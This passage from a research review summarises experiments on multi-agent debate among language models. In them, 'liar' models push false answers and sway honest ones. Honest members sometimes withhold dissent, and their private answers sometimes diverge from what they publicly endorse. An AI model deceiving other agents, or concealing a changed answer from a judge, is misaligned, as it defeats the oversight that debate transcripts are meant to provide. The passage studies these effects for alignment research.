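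The liars in *MADBench* also converted few honest members. At most 3.3% of those who began with the right answer switched to a wrong one, whereas a single liar in Huang and colleagues' experiment left 44.8% of the honest members with the false answer. The longer discussion in Huang's experiment probably does not fully explain the difference, because with three liars, five of the six models reached half of their final error rate after one round. Members in *MADBench* could look up documents on many of the questions, while Huang's had to rely on memory. The two experiments also used different models, and susceptibility varied widely between models. On one set of questions, two of Huang's models answered 85% correctly before the discussion, but three liars made one abandon 25% of those correct answers and the other 80%.

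Adding honest members did little to reduce a liar's influence. Huang and colleagues found that one liar persuaded 45.6% of honest members to adopt its false answer when it faced them one at a time, and 39.3% in a group of ten on the same questions, a difference that chance could explain. Members who were persuaded then spread the false answer further. With three liars present, an honest member's chance of adopting it in a given round rose from 9% when no other honest member had adopted it to 66% when at least five had.

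None of these experiments compares liars who can message each other privately with liars who cannot. Huang's three liars shared a goal but had no joint plan, and the liars in *MADBench* were given the same answer in advance.

### When nobody gains by objecting

These experiments measure how easily models give in to persuasion and pressure to conform. They do not test a protocol that rewards debaters for refuting false claims, so they neither confirm nor refute the theory of judged debate.

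Without such a reward, many honest members kept quiet. In Huang's groups with three liars, members who privately gave the right answer openly rejected the false one in only 62% of their turns. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) presents a mathematical model of such silence. In it, members who are right can overturn a wrong majority if dissent is withheld rarely enough. Otherwise, the group does better to vote without discussion.

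The quality of the liar's argument seemed to matter little. Nilayam and colleagues had an adversarial copy of GPT-4.1 send four kinds of message, from a bare wrong answer to a detailed false derivation, and found no consistent difference in how much harm they did. The honest debaters may have been responding to the disagreement itself. If so, refuting the liar's argument would have helped little.

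Judged debate also assumes that the honest debater keeps defending the right answer, but a real model might abandon it, and the transcript may not show the change. With three liars present, the honest members of Huang's groups privately gave the false answer after 52% of their turns but publicly endorsed it in only 20%. Rewarding debaters for winning with their original answer would give them a reason to keep defending it, but none of these experiments offered such a reward.
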